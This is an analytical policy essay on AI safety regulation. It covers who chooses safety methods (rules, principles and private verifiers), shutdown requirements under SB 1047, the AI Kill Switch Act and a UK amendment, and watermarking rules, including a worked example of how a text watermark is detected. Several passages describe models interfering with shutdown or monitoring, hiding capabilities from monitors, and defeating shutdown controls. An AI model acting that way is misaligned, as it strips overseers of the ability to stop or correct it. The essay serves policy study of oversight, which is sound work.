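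The company has changed its mind less about naming techniques. Besides the red-teaming that Amodei asked for, its framework would require a security programme that matches the damage a theft could do, without specifying a type of encryption or hardware. The company has changed its mind about regulators, and now supports an agency with the power to seek fines or stop a developer from releasing more models. But one of its suggested safeguards would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

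## The case for fixing the duty and leaving the method open

Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their models against theft but let them choose the encryption and hardware. Some researchers would also leave methods out of most AI safety law. The legislature would state the objective, and a regulator, a standards body or a licensed private verifier would choose and update the methods. These researchers agree that legislators are bad at picking techniques, but they don't want companies to have the final say.

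### Principles first, specific rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It contrasts rules, which prescribe specific behaviour, with principles, which leave people to work out what to do. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. For AI, a rule might require developers to train models with human feedback, while a principle might require models to be safe and secure. Technique mandates are near the rules end of this range, and most performance standards and management-based regulations are further towards the principles end.

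A legal system can also be vague at one level and precise at another. A statute may set a broad duty, an agency's regulations may narrow it, and a voluntary standard may fill in the technical details. Schuett and colleagues therefore ask how specific each requirement should be and who should write the details.

A requirement should be highly specific only if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. A strong need for legal certainty also favours specific rules, as does a large gap between companies' interests and the public's. Whoever writes the detail should have the expertise, suitable incentives and the ability to revise the requirement as often as necessary, and legislatures are usually the slowest to make revisions.

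Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices listed by the UK government. They would keep red-teaming requirements abstract even in voluntary standards, because best practices didn't exist and a developer's staff knew best how to draw out a model's hidden abilities. They put weight security in the middle of the range, since national security officials have long experience of defending against foreign states. They list readiness to withdraw a model quickly as only one of many ways to prevent misuse, and would keep all the requirements in that group abstract.

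They thought rules on marking AI-generated content could be rather specific, because standards for recording where content came from already existed. This is hard to reconcile with their own test, since they accepted that watermarks did not reliably survive tampering, and engineers can agree on a standard format without evidence that it prevents deception.

For the time being, they recommended a binding duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, close supervision by regulators and outside experts, and urgent hiring of skilled officials. Some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. The law would become more specific as best practices emerged. Schuett and colleagues name three conditions that would favour a more rule-heavy approach:

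- Adequate safety measures exist, and policymakers can turn them into requirements.
- People outside the AI companies, such as academics, can improve safety methods about as well as the companies can.
- Legal certainty is a main aim of the policy.

In July 2024 they believed that these conditions did not yet hold in general, though governments could already specify what information developers should report. They set no date for reviewing this and no test for whether a measure is adequate, so a company could keep arguing that it is too early.

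Regulation can also move from detailed rules towards principles, as US nuclear regulation did from the 1990s. The early rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Schuett and colleagues point out that US nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, whereas AI regulators begin with less.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in the UK. Anderljung helped to write both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first. But the history in the second paper shows the limits of principles without a binding duty. In 2022 the UK government proposed a common set of principles for its existing regulators, asked them to prefer guidance or voluntary measures, and told them to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology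 itself. That left the development of powerful models largely unregulated. A new government promised in 2024 to fill the gap, but had not done so when the paper was written.

### Paying private regulators to find the method

A principles-based regulator needs experts whom governments struggle to hire. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes a solution. The government would set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the law would have to buy services from one of these regulators. Competition between the regulators would draw money and talent into finding better methods.

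Suppose a government wanted to limit the theft of model weights. One private regulator might make its clients use special hardware, while another might rely on constant monitoring and staged attacks. If thieves kept stealing weights from one regulator's clients, the government could withdraw that regulator's licence without amending any statute.

Under this arrangement, unlike self-regulation, the government chooses the outcome. But it also has to measure that outcome to tell a good private regulator from a lenient one. Thefts of model weights are rare and AI catastrophes would be rarer still, so a regulator that demanded very little could have a clean record for years, and would probably be cheaper. A later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), concedes that the approach won't work in all circumstances but urges governments to make room for it quickly.

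### What California has enacted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves the method to the developer. Each large developer of the most advanced models must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. An earlier version of the bill would also have made developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the state's Attorney General. Legislators dropped that duty, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

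SB 813 created a role for outside experts, called independent verification organisations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating them. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers whether the applicant has enough expertise and independence. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

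No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. California has therefore adopted the approved private verifiers from Hadfield's proposal, but not the requirement that developers hire them, which would guarantee the verifiers customers.

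The companion law covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. Registered auditors must disclose their procedures and follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. The agency doesn't have to test auditors' competence before registering them, but it can investigate complaints and remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

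In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would go further by making large developers hire a licensed verifier to check their compliance twice a year. The verifier would also assess whether each developer's safety framework was adequate.

| Law or draft | Who chooses the method? | Who checks? | Who can withdraw recognition? |
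|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | No outside auditor required | Nobody, since developers need no recognition |
| SB 813 | The verifier proposes its methods of assessment | A designated verifier, if the developer hires one | The state agency |
| AB 1405 | The auditor, using industry standards where suitable ones exist | A registered auditor | The state agency |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The developer chooses its safety methods | A licensed verifier, twice a year | A new federal centre |

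### Do companies end up grading themselves?

SB 53 requires a company to keep its own promises, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less. The commitments to "consider" a pause in companies' voluntary policies suggest that some companies will take advantage of this. Publishing the frameworks helps a little, because critics can compare them.

Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, but they are unsure whether this favours specific rules or principles. Companies can't be trusted to interpret a principle, which could favour rules, but they also look for loopholes in rules, which could favour principles. They give the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal as an example of the loophole problem.

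Their remedy is close supervision, which assumes that officials can judge a safety plan much more easily than they can write one. That is reasonable for the security of model weights, where an official can hire people to attack the system. It is more doubtful when nobody knows what a good plan looks like. An official can compare one company's argument that its model will not resist shutdown with other companies' arguments. The comparison may expose a company that has skipped a common test, but it won't expose a mistake that all the companies make.

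Compulsory audits would make it harder for companies to grade themselves, depending on what the auditor has to judge. The bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026 would require auditors to report each year on a developer's compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. A developer could still do well in such an audit by carefully following a weak plan. The federal draft addresses this more directly because it would require verifiers to judge the plan itself. But they would need some idea of what an adequate plan contains, and the science on that is unsettled.

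### Will paid verifiers be lenient?

Under SB 813, a verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work or having a financial interest that would impair their independence. It also bars people from working on an audit of a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months.

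These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor next year. Auditors may also hope to work for the companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so outsiders may have trouble telling whether an audit was lenient.

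The recommendations California released in November 2026 include stronger remedies. The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, which would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from government money or a pooled fund, and letting them publish their disagreements with the developer. Pooled funding would directly address auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit, while assignment alone could still leave each company paying its own auditor.

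State assignment also conflicts with the idea behind regulatory markets. Verifiers that don't compete for clients have less reason to be lenient, but they also lose the commercial reward for inventing a better method. The state could give more work to verifiers that find more real faults, though it would need its own experts to judge which faults were real. There may also be few auditors to assign. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent".

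### When guidance works like a mandate

The history of SB 813 shows how much the influence of voluntary guidance depends on the legal reward for following it. Under an early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This safe harbour, a legal protection for firms that follow a specified practice, would have given developers a strong reason to adopt whatever techniques the certifiers preferred.

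Legislators removed the presumption. Under the final law an audit is only relevant evidence, and failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself. This gives developers more freedom, but many of their lawyers would still rather show a court an audit based on a recognised standard than defend an unusual method.

A version from June 2026 would have set up a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The Alliance for Secure AI praised it for keeping technical requirements out of statute, where they might become obsolete before they took effect. The Chamber of Commerce feared that the standards could become "de facto regulatory benchmarks" without the public consultation that formal regulations require. Both could have been right, since companies may feel bound to follow a standard even if the commission can easily update it.

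The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state is now less likely to invent a bad technical standard, but more likely to endorse whatever the largest companies already do. AB 1405 could strengthen this effect by telling auditors to follow industry standards. If one of those standards specified a particular watermark or test, auditors would look for it and companies would use it. The EU's codes of practice could have the same result.

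Schuett and colleagues warn against too much detail at every level, including voluntary standards. They note that a standards body can be slow to update a text when many parties have to agree on it. Moving a technique from a statute to an industry standard may therefore do little to speed up its replacement.

Companies would have more freedom if they could choose among several verifiers with different methods. A developer with a promising new technique could leave a verifier that insisted on the old one. But a developer with poor safety practices could also choose a more lenient verifier, and the state would need enough expertise to tell these two cases apart.

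## Requirements to be able to shut a model down

Most shutdown proposals require developers to be able to shut a model down but let them choose the method. Drafters still have to decide what must stop, who can order it, and when an order is justified. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) called all three points "dangerously unclear" in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare.

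Three American proposals treat shutdown requirements differently: the vetoed SB 1047, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, and California's recommendations of November 2026. The recommendations are not yet law, but Saxena (2026) reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed before he left office.

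### What has to stop

SB 1047 had the clearest definition of a shutdown. In the June 2024 version, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a "full shutdown" covered the training of a model, the model itself, and all copies and modified versions the developer controlled. A developer had to have this ability before training began and describe in its safety protocol when it would use it. A later version, described in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, required the ability to shut down "promptly", but the summary doesn't give a time limit.

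SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down any machines a customer was using to train a covered model. This would have given the authorities a second way to stop a training run if the developer refused to stop it or had lost control of it.

The federal bill lists four abilities. A company would have to be able to:

- stop a model's inference, the computation that produces its answers;
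- end users' access to the model;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Department of Homeland Security considers risky;
- shut the model down.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft does not define shutting down. The term presumably means more than stopping inference, which the draft lists separately. It can't mean deleting the weights after an emergency order, because the company would have to preserve them. The draft also doesn't mention training, so a company with no quick way to stop a training run could argue that it complied.

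When the Department writes the binding rule, it must also consider requiring milder measures, though it doesn't have to adopt them. A company might slow the model's answers, limit its computing power, restrict users' access, disable one capability, suspend the model, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Department must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. California's recommendations are similar. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reported that the state has in mind several layers of intervention, not a simple on-off switch.

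| | SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the ability? | Developers of very large models, and cluster operators for training | Large commercial providers | AI companies |
| Does it cover training? | Yes | Not mentioned | Not specified in the state's summary |
| Who can order a shutdown? | A court, in a case brought by the Attorney General | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The state |
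| On what grounds? | Harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | A listed type of incident has occurred | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain |

The binding federal rule is due in 90 days, but the voluntary standards are not due for 180 days, so companies might have to build their systems before they see the government's advice. The standards might then describe whatever the largest companies had already built.

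### Which systems the federal bill covers

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to a company that meets three tests. It must operate a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a product that includes such a system. It must offer the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

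The bill covers products that include a large model, so it could apply to a cloud company that resells someone else's model. That would help with shutdown, since the cloud company may control machines that the developer doesn't.

The revenue test leaves a gap for newly released models. If a start-up released its first large model in March 2027, it would have earned nothing from the model in 2026, so the duty could not apply before January 2028, however capable the model was. An established company might make the same argument about each new model, because the draft doesn't make clear whether revenue from older models counts. The Department could close this gap when it updates the definitions.

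The draft bill doesn't cover a company that only uses its system internally. It is less clear whether it covers the internal model of a company that sells one model and runs a stronger one internally. The bill requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology", which might include the internal model, but a lawyer could argue that each system has to meet the tests separately. This matters because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and an internal model with access to the company's computers could do serious damage.

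The bill also excludes red-teaming and other structured testing from its list of incidents, so bad behaviour in a test would not have to be reported and could not lead to an emergency order. Without this exclusion, companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous behaviour. But some tests go wrong, as in the Hugging Face incident. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion should end once a model gets out. The bill does not define "other structured testing", however, so a company could argue that the exclusion still applies.

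### When the government could step in

The federal bill's definition of an incident covers more than catastrophes. It includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, as well as sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, and loss of control. The draft defines loss of control as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover a model that misunderstood a routine request. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the government's response must be proportionate.

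The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu describes a power to slow or stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the draft, the power could be used only after the Secretary of Homeland Security had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determined that an incident had occurred, so it is less preventive than that description suggests. The company would then have to comply, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Department would check this by audit, inspection or similar means.

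A company could ask the Department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Department didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. A mistaken shutdown of even a few days would be expensive for a company that earns hundreds of millions of dollars from a model.

California's proposed power could be used earlier, before any harm had occurred, but officials would have to predict the harm. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a compliance website, points out that the state's summary doesn't specify what evidence would show an emergency. It finds the same problem in the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal outlined in November 2026 that would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

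Another difficulty with California's grounds is that a legal order may change the mind of a developer that is unwilling to contain its model, but achieves little when the developer is unable to. In that case, the state would need help from whoever runs the machines.

### What a shutdown involves

Stopping inference is the simplest step when the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can close the programs that run the model or, if they don't respond, cut the power. The model then stops producing answers, but actions it has already started may continue. For example, a program that an AI agent has launched on another company's computer can finish without the model.

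Cutting access means cancelling users' accounts and the digital keys that customers' software uses to reach the model. The developer controls these and can block one customer while serving the rest. The developer usually can't cancel the passwords that customers have given their agents for email, databases or bank accounts, so each customer has to do that.

Training often runs on different machines from the public service, so stopping one doesn't have to stop the other. A developer can halt a training run and save the latest version of the model. If the developer rents the machines, their owner can also stop the run, which is why SB 1047's duty on cluster operators was useful.

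Copies of a model are harder to shut down when they run on machines the developer doesn't control. When a cloud company hosts a model for its own customers, the contract and the technical setup determine whether the developer can withdraw it remotely or has to ask the cloud company's staff to do it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has no such contract or technical link with most of the people running it. The developer could build a remote switch into the software it distributes, but users can remove the switch from their copies, and so could a thief who stole the weights.

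Finally, customers whose services depend on the model have to switch them to something else. The developer can keep an older version available, but it may share the fault that caused the shutdown. Also, only the customers know which of their systems will fail and in what order.

### A hospital that depends on the model

Suppose a developer runs a model on its own servers and also offers it through two cloud companies. A hospital group uses it through the second cloud to summarise patients' records, sort incoming messages and draft test orders. The model begins to interfere with several other customers' monitoring systems, and the Secretary orders a shutdown.

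The developer stops its own servers and cancels its customers' keys. It can withdraw the model from the first cloud remotely. To withdraw it from the second, the developer has to call an engineer, who must confirm that the request is real before disconnecting hundreds of customers. The federal order directly binds the second cloud company only if the company meets the bill's tests and the order is addressed to it. Otherwise, the developer depends on its contract with the company.

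The hospital may learn of the order when its software stops working, because the duty to notify users applies only after the order and only where practicable. Test orders that the model has already sent to the laboratory remain in the queue, and someone has to check them. Doctors can read the records themselves, but they will work more slowly. The hospital could switch to an older version of the model if it has kept one ready and has reason to believe that version is safe. A rival's model might be less likely to have the same fault, but staff would need to have tested it on the hospital's records beforehand.

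Milder measures might work better here. If the danger comes from the model's ability to operate other computers, the developer could disable that ability and let the hospital keep receiving summaries. If the fault affects everything the model does, the hospital will have to manage without it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this continuity problem for businesses soon after Lieu introduced the bill. A requirement that falls only on developers does not make customers prepare for a shutdown.

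Meanwhile, a clinic running an open-weight model on its own computer would notice nothing, even if that model had the same fault.

### Fei-Fei Li's objection

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in a Fortune article in August 2024 that SB 1047's kill switch requirement would harm open-source development. She wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that someone could delete it.

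By then, the bill already limited the duty to models that developers themselves controlled, according to the June committee analysis. The analysis also stated that models people downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch. This answers most of Li's objection, but not all of it is resolved, because a court could still have ordered someone who broke the law to delete a model and its weights. It could do so only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

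The drawback of this limit is that a developer that publishes its weights no longer has to be able to stop the copies other people run, which nobody can recall. SB 1047 dealt with this partly through other duties, such as assessing a model's dangers and adding safeguards before release. For open-weight models, the decision to publish therefore matters much more than any later shutdown.

The federal draft doesn't explicitly limit its shutdown requirement to models that a company controls. A company that sold access to a model and also published its weights might be unable to meet the requirement in full. The Department must consider how companies release their weights when it defines which systems the law covers, so it could add a limit like California's. If it didn't, Li's objection would apply more strongly to the federal rule than it did to SB 1047.

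After the veto, California convened a group of experts that included Li. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, the group supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections in its report but didn't mention a kill switch. The omission doesn't show whether the experts opposed the idea or had other priorities.

### Britain's data-centre amendment

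In the UK, an amendment tabled by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with support from several parties, would have placed the duty on the companies that run the computers. The campaign group ControlAI, which published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, helped him with it. In a debate on 2 June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel argued that Britain could not "pull the plug" if a dangerous AI system attacked or took over its data centres.

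The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let regulations give a minister power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep secure communication channels, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming work.

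This approach could reach an open-weight model running in a British data centre, because the operator can disconnect the machines no matter who developed the model. It could also affect many customers unconnected to the emergency, since a data centre may host services for banks and hospitals as well as AI systems.

In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a version that would also cover companies deploying AI systems on a large scale (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Failing to comply with the preparation duties would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

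The government rejected the idea in September 2026, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, relaying the BBC). This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop a model that runs worldwide, but it is weaker against Sobel's example of an AI system taking over a data centre in Britain, where disconnecting the machines could help. In October the government proposed a narrower amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

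### How well would it work?

A timed shutdown drill on a model in everyday use, including the copies hosted by cloud companies, would be a convincing test. Bureau of AI recommends that organisations record how they can disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else stops working. Sobel's amendment would make exercises compulsory, while the federal draft bill would not. California wants companies' shutdown protocols to be "verified", in the Governor's words, but reading a protocol is a much weaker check than watching a shutdown. Under the federal bill, outsiders might not see the results of any drill, because non-public information that companies give the Department would be exempt from disclosure.

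Some models have interfered with shutdown or monitoring, so the model itself might adapt to defeat shutdown controls, as might people with stolen copies. A drill with a cooperative model therefore doesn't show that a shutdown would work against an uncooperative one. Developers can reduce the problem by putting the controls on separate systems the model can't access, and testers can then try to defeat them. These measures don't help with copies outside the developer's control.

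In real use, staff also have to be willing to shut the model down, and they may hesitate if acting on a false alarm would cut off hospitals and cost the company millions of dollars. The federal bill also doesn't count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible for faults found in drills, since companies should be encouraged to look for them, but the bill makes no exception for a shutdown system that fails during an emergency.

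Having a shutdown system is also only a proxy for preventing harm. A shutdown can stop an ongoing attack, but it can't recover stolen data or take back weapon instructions that someone has already read. How much damage it prevents depends partly on how quickly someone detects the problem, so a company that can stop its model in one minute gains little if it takes a week to notice the problem.

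## Requirements to watermark AI-generated content

The EU's rules on AI-generated content are more specific than most shutdown proposals, which leave the method to the developer. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. A voluntary code names the kinds of mark to use.

### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) covers images, audio, video and text. Providers must put a detectable, machine-readable mark in the output. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems), but only as far as current technology allows, given the type of content and the cost.

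In its July 2026 guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) explains that a mark without a working detector does not comply. The guidelines exclude source code, single words and short captions, and messages that only machines read. Providers may use one or more techniques, including methods supplied by another company. The article is therefore looser than a rule that names a particular watermark. But it sets no numerical thresholds for its four criteria, so a company can't tell from the law, for example, how often a mark must survive a screenshot.

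Six independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which was published on 10 June 2026. They concluded that in most cases no single technique meets all four criteria, so they ask for two layers of marking on images, audio and video: digitally signed metadata, which is information stored in the file, and a watermark that people can't see or hear.

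Text in a PDF or Word document also needs both layers. Text copied out of a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The Code exempts very short text but requires a watermark on anything longer than 200 tokens, which are words or parts of words, although it states that watermarks may be less reliable on such text than on very long text.

Companies that sign must also offer a free detection tool. The tool must be open to the public if they may see the content, but a company may limit its detector for watermarked text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because the results could mislead others.

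The Code's equivalence clause allows a company to use a different technique, or only one, if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the EU's AI Board declared the Code adequate in July. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) notes that signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but that companies that comply another way will have to justify their approach case by case and can expect more questions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

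The European Commission (2026) lists 103 organisations that had signed the part for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but Article 50(2) binds companies that offer generative systems in the EU whether or not they sign.

### How the Code changed between drafts

The experts published a first draft in December 2025 and a second in March 2026. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version drops some of the early prescriptions and gives more technical detail on others.

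| Subject | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several | At least two | At least two, with exceptions |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Record of each editing step | Required where possible | Optional | Optional |
| Detection that needs no mark | Required of model providers | Optional | Optional |
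| Marks built into open-weight models | Required | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Short text | No exemption | Exempt if too short for a reliable watermark | Exempt up to 200 tokens |
| Public watermark that points to the right detector | One possible approach | Required for images, audio and video | One of four options |
| Proof that another method is as good | No procedure | Independently verified benchmarks | Recognised benchmarks, or internal tests until these exist |

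Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they made measures voluntary where these exceeded what the law required. Other optional measures were technically weak. The final Code describes forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, as too immature to meet the legal criteria. If the December text had become binding, model providers would have had to build a forensic detection tool, which the drafters rejected six months later.

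The change to the text rule is harder to defend. The March draft exempted text that was too short to watermark reliably, so the exemption depended on how well the technique worked. The final version replaced that test with a fixed length. Companies can more easily tell what they have to do, but they must watermark a 250-token message even if they have tested the mark and found it unreliable.

The equivalence clause became easier to use. In March, a company with a new technique would have needed independently verified benchmarks, which didn't exist. It can now rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities can review. This reduces the risk of lock-in, but it also lets a company with a weak technique choose the tests.

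The final Code is stricter about making different companies' detectors work together. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a shared way to find the right detector for a watermark. Without one, a journalist with a suspicious video might have to try every company's detector.

### Dates, and the rules in California and China

Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in mid-2026, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The delay doesn't cover Article 50(4), which requires organisations to tell the audience when they use AI to make deepfakes. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, officials will review the Code at least every two years.

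California's SB 942 requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The law doesn't cover text, so it avoids the least reliable kind of watermark. AB 853, the 2025 amendment, moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for camera makers from 2028.

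China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, as well as hidden labels in a file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and warn users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. China therefore relies on metadata, which is easier to standardise than a watermark but easier to lose.

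### Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

To label content with metadata, the AI system adds a record to the file identifying it as AI-generated, and the provider signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed it. A false match is extremely unlikely. But many apps discard metadata, including the signed record, when they convert or compress a file.

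A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, the system slightly changes many pixels in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Because the pattern extends across the image, some of it can survive compression or cropping. Detection is statistical, however, so the detector can miss a real watermark or report one that isn't there.

With fingerprinting, the provider doesn't change the file but keeps a short description of it in a database. Someone who later finds the file can ask the provider to look for a match. Logging does the same for text by keeping a copy of it. Nobody can strip a fingerprint from the file, but the provider has to keep records of everything its users make, which creates privacy risks and costs. Neither method is sufficient by itself under the Code.

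### How a text watermark works

Text is hard to watermark because changing even one word can change the meaning. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a widely studied solution, often called the green-list method, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every possible next token. Before the model picks one, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The lists change at every step, so a reader sees no pattern. If only one token makes sense, the model can still choose it even if it is on the red list.

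The detector uses the same key to rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. In 200 tokens written without the key, the detector expects about 100 green ones. The variance is 200 × ½ × ½ = 50, so the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130 green tokens, it calculates

z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2.

The count is 4.2 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high, so the score is good evidence of a watermark.

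Now suppose someone rewrites the passage and the new version has 112 green tokens out of 200. The score falls to

z = (112 − 100)/√50 ≈ 1.7.

Unmarked text would score at least that high about one time in 20. A university that applied this threshold to 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag about 500 of them. A higher threshold would flag fewer, but it would miss the rewritten passage.

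A watermark is easier to detect after a rewrite if the text is longer. If the share of green tokens stayed at 56%, as in the rewritten passage, the detector would need about 1,100 tokens to reach a score of 4. This is consistent with an experiment that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported later in 2023. After people paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. A 200-token rule therefore covers many messages that can carry a watermark but are too short for it to survive a careful rewrite.

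The calculation also assumes that each token is an independent trial. Repeated phrases break that assumption and can produce false positives if the detector counts every repetition. Factual answers can produce false negatives, because the model has few alternative words to choose from and can add only a weak mark.

Google's SynthID-Text, which uses a different method of choosing tokens, showed that a company could watermark text at scale. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial covering nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot. Users rated the watermarked and unwatermarked responses about equally. This answered a common worry that watermarking lowers quality, but the trial didn't test whether the watermark survived rewriting.

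### Three uses of a mark

Watermarks can be used to label AI-generated content, catch deception, or trace a source. A mark that works well for labelling the output of honest providers may do little for the other two purposes.

Labelling is the easiest of these tasks. A picture agency may want to separate AI-generated images from photographs, or a search engine may want to tell its users which is which. Most people who make AI-generated images have no reason to hide that they used AI, so the mark only has to survive ordinary handling. The labels are still useful if a few marks are lost.

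Someone who wants to deceive people has a reason to remove the watermark or use a system that doesn't add one. Suppose campaigners spread 1,000 fake images before an election, 700 of them made with services that add watermarks. If 90% of the watermarks survive, a detector finds 630 of the fakes. If the campaigners then learn about the detector and switch to unmarked services for half of those 700 images, it finds only 315, even though watermarks survive at the same rate.

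A watermark will still expose careless deceivers, and there may be many of them, but people may start to assume that unmarked images are genuine. Somebody could also copy a mark onto a real photograph to make it look fake, which could discredit evidence of a crime. The Code sensibly requires companies to assess both the removal and the copying of marks.

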